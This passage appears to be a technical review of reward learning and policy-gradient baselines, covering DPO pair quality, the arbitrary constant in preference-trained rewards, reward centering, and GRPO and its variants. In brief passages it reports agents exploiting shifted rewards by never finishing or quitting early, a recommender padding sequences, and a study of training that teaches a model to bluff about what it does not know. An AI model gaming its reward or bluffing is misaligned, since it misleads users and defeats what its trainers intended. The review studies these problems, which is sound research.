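Preferred answers from a model 11 points worse than the student still improved the student, as long as the rejected answers were even worse. In a separate test, training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the preferred answers from a set written by weaker models lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

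The level of quality still mattered in some cases. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The student's gains grew with the average gap between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. But preferred answers from the 1.5B model helped less than their gap predicted, probably because they were so much worse than the student's own. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. The probabilities of both answers fell in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned to avoid good behaviour because even the rejected answers were better than its own.

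An average gap also hides how widely pairs from the same two models can differ, so *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between the models from the gap within each pair.

In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model learned which direction to change in but not where to stop. Before training, its answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
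|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three headings to two, and it made almost every word a heading. They count this as a success because they had defined quality as the number of headings. But raters who prefer three headings to two probably don't want 81. The pairs didn't show at what point more headings stopped being better, whereas training the model to imitate examples kept it close to the number of headings they contained.

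### Pairs of good answers and pairs of bad ones

Pang and colleagues tested whether it matters if both answers in a pair are good or both bad. They selected 2,000 pairs of high-quality answers and 2,000 of low-quality answers, then used DPO to train two models on each set. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on 805 questions, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before DPO | High-quality pairs | Low-quality pairs |
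|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality helps slightly, but much less than the gap between the answers. Their results hardly support even a slight effect. High-quality pairs did better than low-quality pairs with Mistral but slightly worse with LLaMA, and both sets left LLaMA below its starting point. Without the adjustment for length, low-quality pairs led by about 10 questions with LLaMA, and high-quality pairs led by about 4 with Mistral. These differences are only slightly larger than the two models' standard errors before DPO.

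The test also removed the signal that DPO is supposed to learn from, because both answers in every pair had the same quality score. A better test would keep the gap between the two scores constant and change only their level, for example by comparing training on answers scored 5 and 4 with training on answers scored 2 and 1.

### When a score has to mean something by itself

The missing constant doesn't matter when the reward model is only used to choose among answers to one prompt, as with any fixed set of options.

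The constant added to all of a prompt's scores matters when scores from different prompts are compared. Suppose an engineer has a large collection of answers and keeps the half with the highest scores to train the next model. Some prompts will have arbitrarily high constants, and the engineer will keep too many of their answers. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this, but it also keeps poor answers from prompts that had no good ones.

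The constants also matter when the right decision may be to use none of the answers, as when a chatbot should pass a question to a person instead of sending its best draft. Zhao recommends testing reward models partly on how well they predict new comparisons, instead of reading the raw score as a measure of quality. But a reward model could predict every comparison correctly and still have useless constants, so it may not be fit for deciding when to reject every answer.

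Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) faced a similar limit with robots in *Rewarding DINO*. They trained a model to judge from camera images which of two situations is closer to completing a task. They left out pairs of equal value and did not train the model to recognise success. To train simulated robots, they therefore took the reward for finishing from a separate success signal and used the learned score only as a potential for shaping, which doesn't need an absolute level.

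### An agent that controls when the episode ends

An unknown constant in the reward is most harmful when the agent adds up rewards over time and can decide when to stop. Suppose an agent has to walk to a door and receives a reward of −0.1 for each step. Raters compare three-step recordings of it. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step raises the total for each recording by 0.6, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the reward for each step changes from −0.1 to +0.1.

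| Reward per step | Reach the door in 10 steps | Wander for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | −100 |
| +0.1 | 1 | 100 |

With the shifted reward, the agent does best by never finishing. Discounting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, wandering forever is worth 10, so an agent next to the door would go through it only for a reward of more than 10. A shift in the other direction can make an agent end a task it should continue, like the CartPole agent that drops its pole.

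Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that such a shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length. In their experiments on grids where episode length could vary, the standard method performed catastrophically without a correction, with both human and simulated preferences.

In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of using scores learned from simulated preferences. One agent took the highest-scoring action in each state, so adding a constant to every score would not change its choices. The other treated the scores as rewards and added them up over time. The two performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the results fitted the explanation that an agent that adds up scores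 never finishes if some loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Whether it is better to finish depends on the task.

Similar errors occur in agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with only positive rewards kept going until the time limit in every environment and never learned the task. Agents with only negative rewards did well when only success could end the episode, but often ended it early by failing when that was possible. A bias that suits the task can therefore be mistaken for skill. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tests that reveal this bias. Every step gives a reward of 1 in the first and -1 in the second, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does badly on the first and well on the second.

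One way to avoid the problem is to make every episode the same length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this, although its reason was that the endings gave away information about the task. Another way is to choose the sign of the rewards by hand. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) made all rewards negative in a landing task, where the end of an episode generally meant success.

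Knox and colleagues instead let recordings continue after the agent has finished, with a reward of 0 for each further step. In one three-step recording, for example, the agent might reach the door on the first step, while in another it is still walking at the end. If each step until the agent finishes has a reward of −0.1, the totals are −0.1 and −0.3, so the first recording is better. If the reward is 0.1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second is better. A rater's choice between the two therefore helps to determine the constant. In the 2023 experiments, extending the recordings moved the highest score in each state closer to its correct value of 0, but not all the way.

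Chatbot training usually avoids the problem because, as Knox and colleagues note, it treats each answer as a separate decision and ignores what happens later in the conversation. If trainers summed the scores over a whole conversation, an arbitrary positive constant in each score would reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation, and a negative one would reward it for ending it early.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters may judge how far each step falls short of the best available one, rather than compare total rewards. Two steps towards the door receive the same total reward as two steps away from it, but most people would prefer to see the agent approach the door. The shortfall model predicted their human raters' choices better than total reward did. In a world without chance, the shortfall is V(s) − (r + V(s′)), where V is the best achievable return, which is the dopamine-like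 error δ without discounting and with its sign reversed. If so, a rater's judgement already takes the future into account, and it has a natural zero because the best step in every state has no shortfall.

### Preferences that run in circles

If the concentration at each point stays constant over time, a bacterium that swims back to its starting point has met rises and falls that add up to zero. Pairwise preferences don't have to be consistent in this way, since a rater may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits all three choices, because A would have to score higher than itself, so there is no underlying level to recover from the comparisons.

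Preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts an even split in every comparison, although every vote was two to one.

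A learner that always switches to the preferred answer would go from C to B to A and back to C, and every switch would register as an improvement. One-sided progress rewards similarly made agents ride in circles, but the designers could remove that loop by penalizing losses. A penalty would not remove this loop, because every switch really is to a preferred answer.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, deal with cycles in the judgements of language models that compare two answers and explain their verdict. They ask for each verdict several times and look for the ranking that agrees with the most votes. If A beats B by 9 votes to 1, B beats C by 8 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 4, the best ranking is A, B, C, which overrules only the narrowest result. The ranking gives the learner a consistent signal even though the judge's own verdicts are inconsistent.

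### Putting a zero back

Trainers need information besides comparisons between arbitrary pairs of answers to give scores an absolute meaning. A fixed threshold would give a reward model a reference point, roughly as a preferred temperature does for *E. coli*.

The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates both an answer's average score and how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because adding a constant to all the averages, or doubling all the averages and spreads together, leaves every prediction unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore label each answer in an additional dataset according to whether it clears a low threshold and a high one. They prove that the probabilities of clearing the two thresholds determine both numbers if opinions follow a normal distribution.

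Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer with an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 50% chance of clearing the second must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. If the standard deviation were known, as in the Bradley–Terry model, one threshold would be enough to find the average.

The anchored models usually predicted preferences better. When trained on MultiPref data, they were 78.4% to 82.1% accurate on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored model was less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. Both benchmarks measure how well the models rank answers, which doesn't require a constant. Some of the gain may come from the extra labels, which Fang and colleagues obtained from strong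 language models or another reward model. A test of the constant would check, on every kind of prompt, whether answers below the low threshold are unacceptable.

Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores in the training data, so the thresholds are relative too. An answer clears the high threshold by scoring higher than most of the answers in that data. If nearly all of those answers were dangerous, some dangerous ones would still clear it.

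Wang and colleagues use reference answers as another kind of anchor. They compare each new answer with a small set written by the reference model, and base its reward on how it ranks among them. If four new answers compete only with each other, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, whether they are all excellent or all terrible. Against fixed reference answers, excellent ones would win nearly every time and terrible ones would lose. The learner gets this difference only if the training method doesn't then subtract the group's average reward.

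Reference answers have a limited range, much like receptors that run out of methylation sites. Once every new answer beats all of them, the rewards are equal and no longer show which answer is best. Adding stronger references would extend the range. Wang and colleagues found that using more reference answers improved training. Their full method scored 41.3% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the judge's probabilities were used as rewards. Because the method also includes competition among the new answers and the repair of cycles, that gain doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed.

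A refusal could also serve as a reference answer. If raters compared every draft with "I can't help with that", a draft that usually lost would not be worth sending, no matter how many other drafts it beat. Skalse and colleagues describe an idealised judge who can compare any behaviour with doing nothing, and this method would bring real ratings closer to that judge's.

For safety, trainers can define the zero directly. Raters label which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is harmful at all. A cost model trained on both kinds of label learns to give harmful answers costs above zero and harmless ones costs below zero. If two answers are both harmful, the comparison sets the distance between their costs, and the separate labels push both above zero. Trainers can then require a chatbot to keep its costs below zero while it maximizes an ordinary reward for helpfulness. With comparisons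 alone, that requirement would be meaningless, because adding a constant to every cost could move all the answers below zero without changing any comparison.

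## Training against an average: reward centering and group-relative optimization

Even when a reward has a meaningful zero, training can discard that zero by using an average reward as the baseline. Some learners subtract the average of their own past rewards. Language models more often learn from several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average.

### A running average of past rewards

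Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied learners whose tasks never end, such as a program that keeps deciding which jobs to accept from a queue. The learner keeps an estimate R̄ of its average reward and subtracts it from each reward R before learning. After every step it updates the estimate:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄)

Here β is a small number that sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose β is 0.01 and every reward rises by 8. The centered reward, R − R̄, jumps by 8 at once. After 100 steps it is still about 3 too high, and after 500 steps it is nearly back to normal. This is exact adaptation, and it works by integral feedback, as in the cell, because R̄ accumulates a fixed fraction of every centered reward.

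| | *E. coli* | Reward centering |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Receptor activity, a | Centered reward, R − R̄ |
| Record of the level | Methyl groups, m | Running average, R̄ |
| Update of the record | dm/dt = k(a₀ − a) | Change in R̄ = β(R − R̄) |
| Resting value of the signal | a₀ | 0 on average |
| What cancels | A factor that multiplies every concentration | A constant added to every reward |

The two mechanisms update their baselines at very different speeds relative to movement. The cell overwrites its record within seconds as it swims, so its signal reflects changes along its path. A centering learner averages over a long stretch of experience, so when the average is 1, a place with a reward of 3 still gives +2 on each visit. The learner also has a value function, which the cell lacks.

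Reward centering subtracts the same number from the reward for every action, unlike the habituation in Dubey and colleagues' agents. In an endless task, centering therefore doesn't change which policy earns the most reward.

The simple running average estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data, which may not be the policy the learner is evaluating. In one test by Naik and colleagues, the estimate settled near 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.25 shifts every learned value by 25. To fix this, they update R̄ with the temporal-difference error δ instead.

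### What centering gains when all rewards shift

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every state's value by c/(1 − γ). An ordinary learner has to learn this shift separately for each state, and small errors can hide the differences that matter for choosing actions. Naik and colleagues give the example of three states visited in a loop, where one step gives a reward of 3 and the other two give nothing. With γ at 0.99, the values are about 101, 99 and 100. After centering, they are about 1, −1 and 0.

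In the queue task, Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which left the best policy unchanged. Learning still differed greatly across the five versions without centering, but the learning curves were nearly identical with it. At a γ of 0.999, the typical size of the learned values was 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested larger problems. They added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained four widely used algorithms. In one task, a running robot's advantage over random behaviour fell by 55% to 96%, depending on the algorithm. Centering completely removed the harm from the added constant. It also usually helped with the original rewards, though a γ very close to 1 still reduced performance in many tasks.

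Researchers disagree about which estimate of the average to use. Wan and colleagues found that the version based on δ worked best, although the simple average did surprisingly well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) argues that this version can become unstable in deep networks, depending on how the learner computes the error. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the simple average and cites evidence that it can perform as well as the version based on δ.

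R̄ still keeps a record of the reward level, and it tracked the true average in every version of the queue task. An engineer could read it to check whether the learner is doing well. But it is a single number for the whole task, so it doesn't show which places are good.

As in CartPole, subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can remove the incentive to do well in a task that ends. In Naik and colleagues' example, every step gives a reward of -1 until the learner reaches a goal, so every centered reward is 0 and reaching the goal sooner earns nothing extra. Sometimes removing an incentive is useful. *ProRL* (2026) trains a system that recommends items in a sequence. Each extra item adds some reward on average, so the system learned to make sequences longer. Subtracting the average reward per step removed that incentive.

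### Two groups with identical advantages

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16. If answer i has reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the group's spread. Some versions leave out the division by σ. Because the group supplies the baseline, trainers don't need a second network to predict rewards.

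Suppose the model writes four answers to each of two prompts.

| Rewards | Average | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

If an answer needs a score of 0.5 to pass, all four answers to the first prompt fail and all four to the second pass. But the answer that scored 0.4 gets a positive advantage, and the one that scored 0.6 gets a negative one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this loss of the absolute scale among GRPO's distortions. Losing the scale is convenient when the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, because those scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which the subtraction cancels.

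Dividing by the spread also discards the size of the differences. Rewards of 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64 would give the same last column. Tobler and colleagues proposed much the same calculation for dopamine neurons.

### A failed answer that beats worse failures

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoRPO* that GRPO can reinforce incorrect responses. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of answers to coding or maths problems. The model rated both answers, and its reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct one higher and −1 or −2 if it didn't. In one case it preferred the wrong answer and received −1. The group's average was −1.125, so this incorrect judgement got an advantage of +0.125.

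Failures with a positive advantage were common early in training, making up 18% of all judgements in one batch. They can occur only with graded rewards, because when every failure scores 0 and every success 1, a failure can never score above the group's average.

Garg and colleagues' remedy, CoRPO, sets a minimum for the baseline:

baseline = max(threshold, group average)

They set the threshold at 0, between the rewards for wrong and right judgements. The failed judgement above would then get an advantage of −1. Once a group's average rises above 0, CoRPO works like GRPO without the division, and a success gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above that average.

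### Why a baseline drops out on average

The reply to this objection is an old theorem. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Training multiplies the advantage of each sampled answer by ∇ln π(y), the change to the network that makes that answer more likely. Subtracting a baseline b therefore removes b·∇ln π(y) from the update. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the amount removed is

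Σ π(y) · b · ∇ln π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y), because ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y)

b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇(Σ π(y)), because the changes add up to the change in the sum

b · ∇(Σ π(y)) = b · ∇1 = 0, because the probabilities always sum to one

The proof requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The group's average depends on it slightly, because it includes that answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only makes the update smaller. In a group of G answers, subtracting the group's average gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the average of the *other* answers' rewards, which doesn't depend on the answer being scored. With four answers, the update is three quarters as large and points in the same direction.

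Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, both wrong and equally likely. Answer A has a reward of −1 and B has −2. With a baseline of 0, training pushes both down, but it pushes B down twice as hard. The probabilities must sum to one, so A becomes more likely. With the average reward of −1.5 as the baseline, A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.5, and A's gain is the same on average. A gains under both baselines because its reward is higher, and a designer can remove this advantage by giving both answers the same reward.

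When every possible answer falls below the threshold, CoRPO's baseline is always 0, so the theorem applies and the average update points the same way as GRPO's without the division. The methods differ on prompts that the model sometimes gets right, because CoRPO's baseline then varies with the answers in the group. In the simplest case, with groups of two and rewards of 1 and −1, CoRPO's average update has the same direction as that of GRPO without the division but is 2 − p times as large, where p is the chance of success. CoRPO therefore gives almost twice as much weight to prompts the model rarely solves. With more than two possible rewards, the direction can also change.

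Garg and colleagues accept that GRPO's baseline is correct on average. Their argument is about what happens in the limited number of groups a real training run samples.

### What a short training run can miss

Suppose a model gives wrong answers A and B 49.5% of the time each, with rewards of −1 and −2, and the right answer C 1% of the time, with a reward of 1. C's average gain is the same under any constant baseline, but the baseline changes which samples produce it. With a baseline of 0, 60% of the gain comes from samples of A and B, because penalizing one answer frees up probability for the others. With the average reward of about −1.5 as the baseline, 99% of the gain comes from the rare samples of C.

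If the model answers this prompt 40 times, there is a two-in-three chance that C never appears. In that case, training against the average would barely change C's probability, whereas training against 0 would raise it. But penalizing A and B raises the probability of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so a wrong answer ten times as likely as C would gain ten times as much.

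The group's average is also a noisy estimate of the true average. Garg and colleagues point out that it is too low in roughly half of all groups, which makes every answer in those groups look better than it is. They consider this more harmful than the opposite error because it makes the model commit too early to answers it already favours.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further error for rewards of 0 and 1. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is 0, so only mixed groups change the model. For a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a mixed group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its average reward is at least 0.125. A right answer therefore always gets less credit than the 0.9 it would get against the model's true average of 0.1. On easy prompts, wrong answers get too small a penalty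 for the same reason.

The error has the opposite sign in unmixed groups, so it averages out over all groups, as the theorem requires. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove it from the mixed groups. Yang and colleagues instead keep a running record of the model's accuracy across batches and use it to adjust the weight of easy and hard prompts, which improved results on five maths benchmarks. Their method restores some information about the level, stored much as R̄ is.

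### Groups that give no signal

If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is all right or all wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a prompt solved 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight give no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured this problem while training Qwen3.5-9B on school maths questions. In one run with groups of four answers, 69% of 800 groups gave no signal. The model got every answer wrong in 55% of the groups and every answer right in another 14.5%. This is far more groups without a signal than the average success rate alone would predict, because the model solved most prompts either nearly always or almost never.

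Nie and colleagues compared the usual method with a fixed reference, which gives every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. Before training, the model answered 25.5% of the test questions correctly. The table shows average accuracy after 200 training steps.

| Group size | Group average, divided by spread | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
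| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With groups of four, the worst of seven runs using the fixed reference reached 64.6%, while the best run using the group average reached 30.6%. Doubling the group size nearly closed the gap, as one would expect if silent groups caused it.

This result may be compatible with the theorem, even though a fixed reference is just another baseline, because the theorem applies to averages and 200 steps may be too few for the rare mixed groups to contribute their share. When every answer fails, the fixed reference makes all of them less likely, and Nie and colleagues prove that this raises, on average, the chance that at least one answer in a group succeeds. A difference in step size doesn't fully explain the results, since a weaker version of the fixed reference still reached 45.9% with a smaller average update than the group method.

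In this experiment, training may partly have taught the model to finish its answers in the expected form, since an accuracy of 25.5% is low for a model of this size on school maths. A penalty on every failed answer could teach that quickly. In a separate test, the fixed reference raised success on a single attempt by 11.9 percentage points but success within 100 attempts by only 2.2, so it mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. The group method also divided by the spread, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting the average.

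The fixed reference also made results much less consistent from run to run, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points compared with 1.2 at a group size of four.

Other remedies keep the group's average and try to produce more mixed groups:

- **Larger groups:** Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, found that going from 5 answers per prompt to 20 improved results but made each training step about four times slower. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt solved half the time needs 11 answers to give 95% of the signal of a very large group, while one solved 5% of the time needs 69.
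- **Discarding silent groups:** A method called DAPO throws them away and samples other prompts instead. This saves wasted updates, but the model learns nothing from problems it always fails.
- **Worked examples:** Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *XRPO*, put solved problems of a similar kind into prompts that the model had always failed. It then solved 15% to 20% of them.

### Dividing by the spread

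The theorem doesn't cover the division by σ. Bay and Yearick show that for rewards of 0 and 1, this division changes what training maximizes from the average success rate p to the average of 2·arcsin(√p). That function is steepest near 0 and 1, so division gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. All else being equal, a group with one right answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's with division, and 44% as large without it.

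Dividing by the group's standard deviation is more harmful when rewards are graded and differ only slightly. *ViRA* (2026) gives the example of 12 correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty, perhaps for being slightly longer. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32 however small the penalty is, whereas a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a recommender system, where a reward difference no larger than the measurement noise can produce an advantage as large as that of the only correct answer in a group.

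*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. In small experiments, the choice may hardly matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and changed these choices one at a time. Accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 53.7%. Removing the division raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one run and 1.8 in the other, about the same as the difference between two runs of the same method.

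### Effects on other prompts

A single network answers every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. The theorem holds for each prompt separately, so a baseline doesn't change these side effects on average. Dividing by the spread does, because it alters how much each prompt counts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when training teaches a model to bluff instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Without division, if the model bluffs equally often on every prompt, the point where training starts to favor bluffing depends on the average success rate but not on group size. With division, it also depends on group size and on how success rates vary between prompts.

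In a short run, reinforcing a lesser failure could also strengthen a bad habit that carries over to other problems. Garg and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained one pair of models to judge code and another to judge maths, then tested each on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
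| Code | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

GRPO did better on the kind of problem it had trained on, and CoRPO did slightly better on the kind it had not. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns more general reasoning, but the differences are small. When models trained on code judged maths, the share of cases judged correctly at least once in 16 attempts was 88.8% with GRPO and 90.1% with CoRPO, a difference of two of the 157 test cases.

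CoRPO changed how training proceeded. Early on, it used the threshold as the baseline for about 70% of its judgements, and penalties outweighed reinforcement by about three to one. It learned hard coding problems more slowly than GRPO but had almost caught up by the end. Garg and colleagues discarded groups in which all rewards were equal, so CoRPO got no benefit from groups in which every attempt failed with the same reward. Those groups supplied much of the extra signal in Nie and colleagues' experiment, which may be one reason CoRPO's gains were so much smaller.

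### A bonus that a group of two cannot register

The theorem also fails when an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group. Trainers who want varied answers sometimes add a bonus for being different from the other answers in the group. In a group of two, each answer differs from the other by the same amount, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the average removes it. Two different good answers then get an advantage of 0, just as two copies of one good answer do.

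Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a bonus of this kind keeps only a third of its intended weight in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size. The weight falls because an answer that differs from the others also raises their rewards, which raises the average subtracted from its own.

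Gao and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the range of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. When they used GRPO with groups of two answers, the model gave the majority's answer almost every time, and its error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. They then credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward instead of comparing its reward with the others'. With the same group size, the error fell to 0.08.
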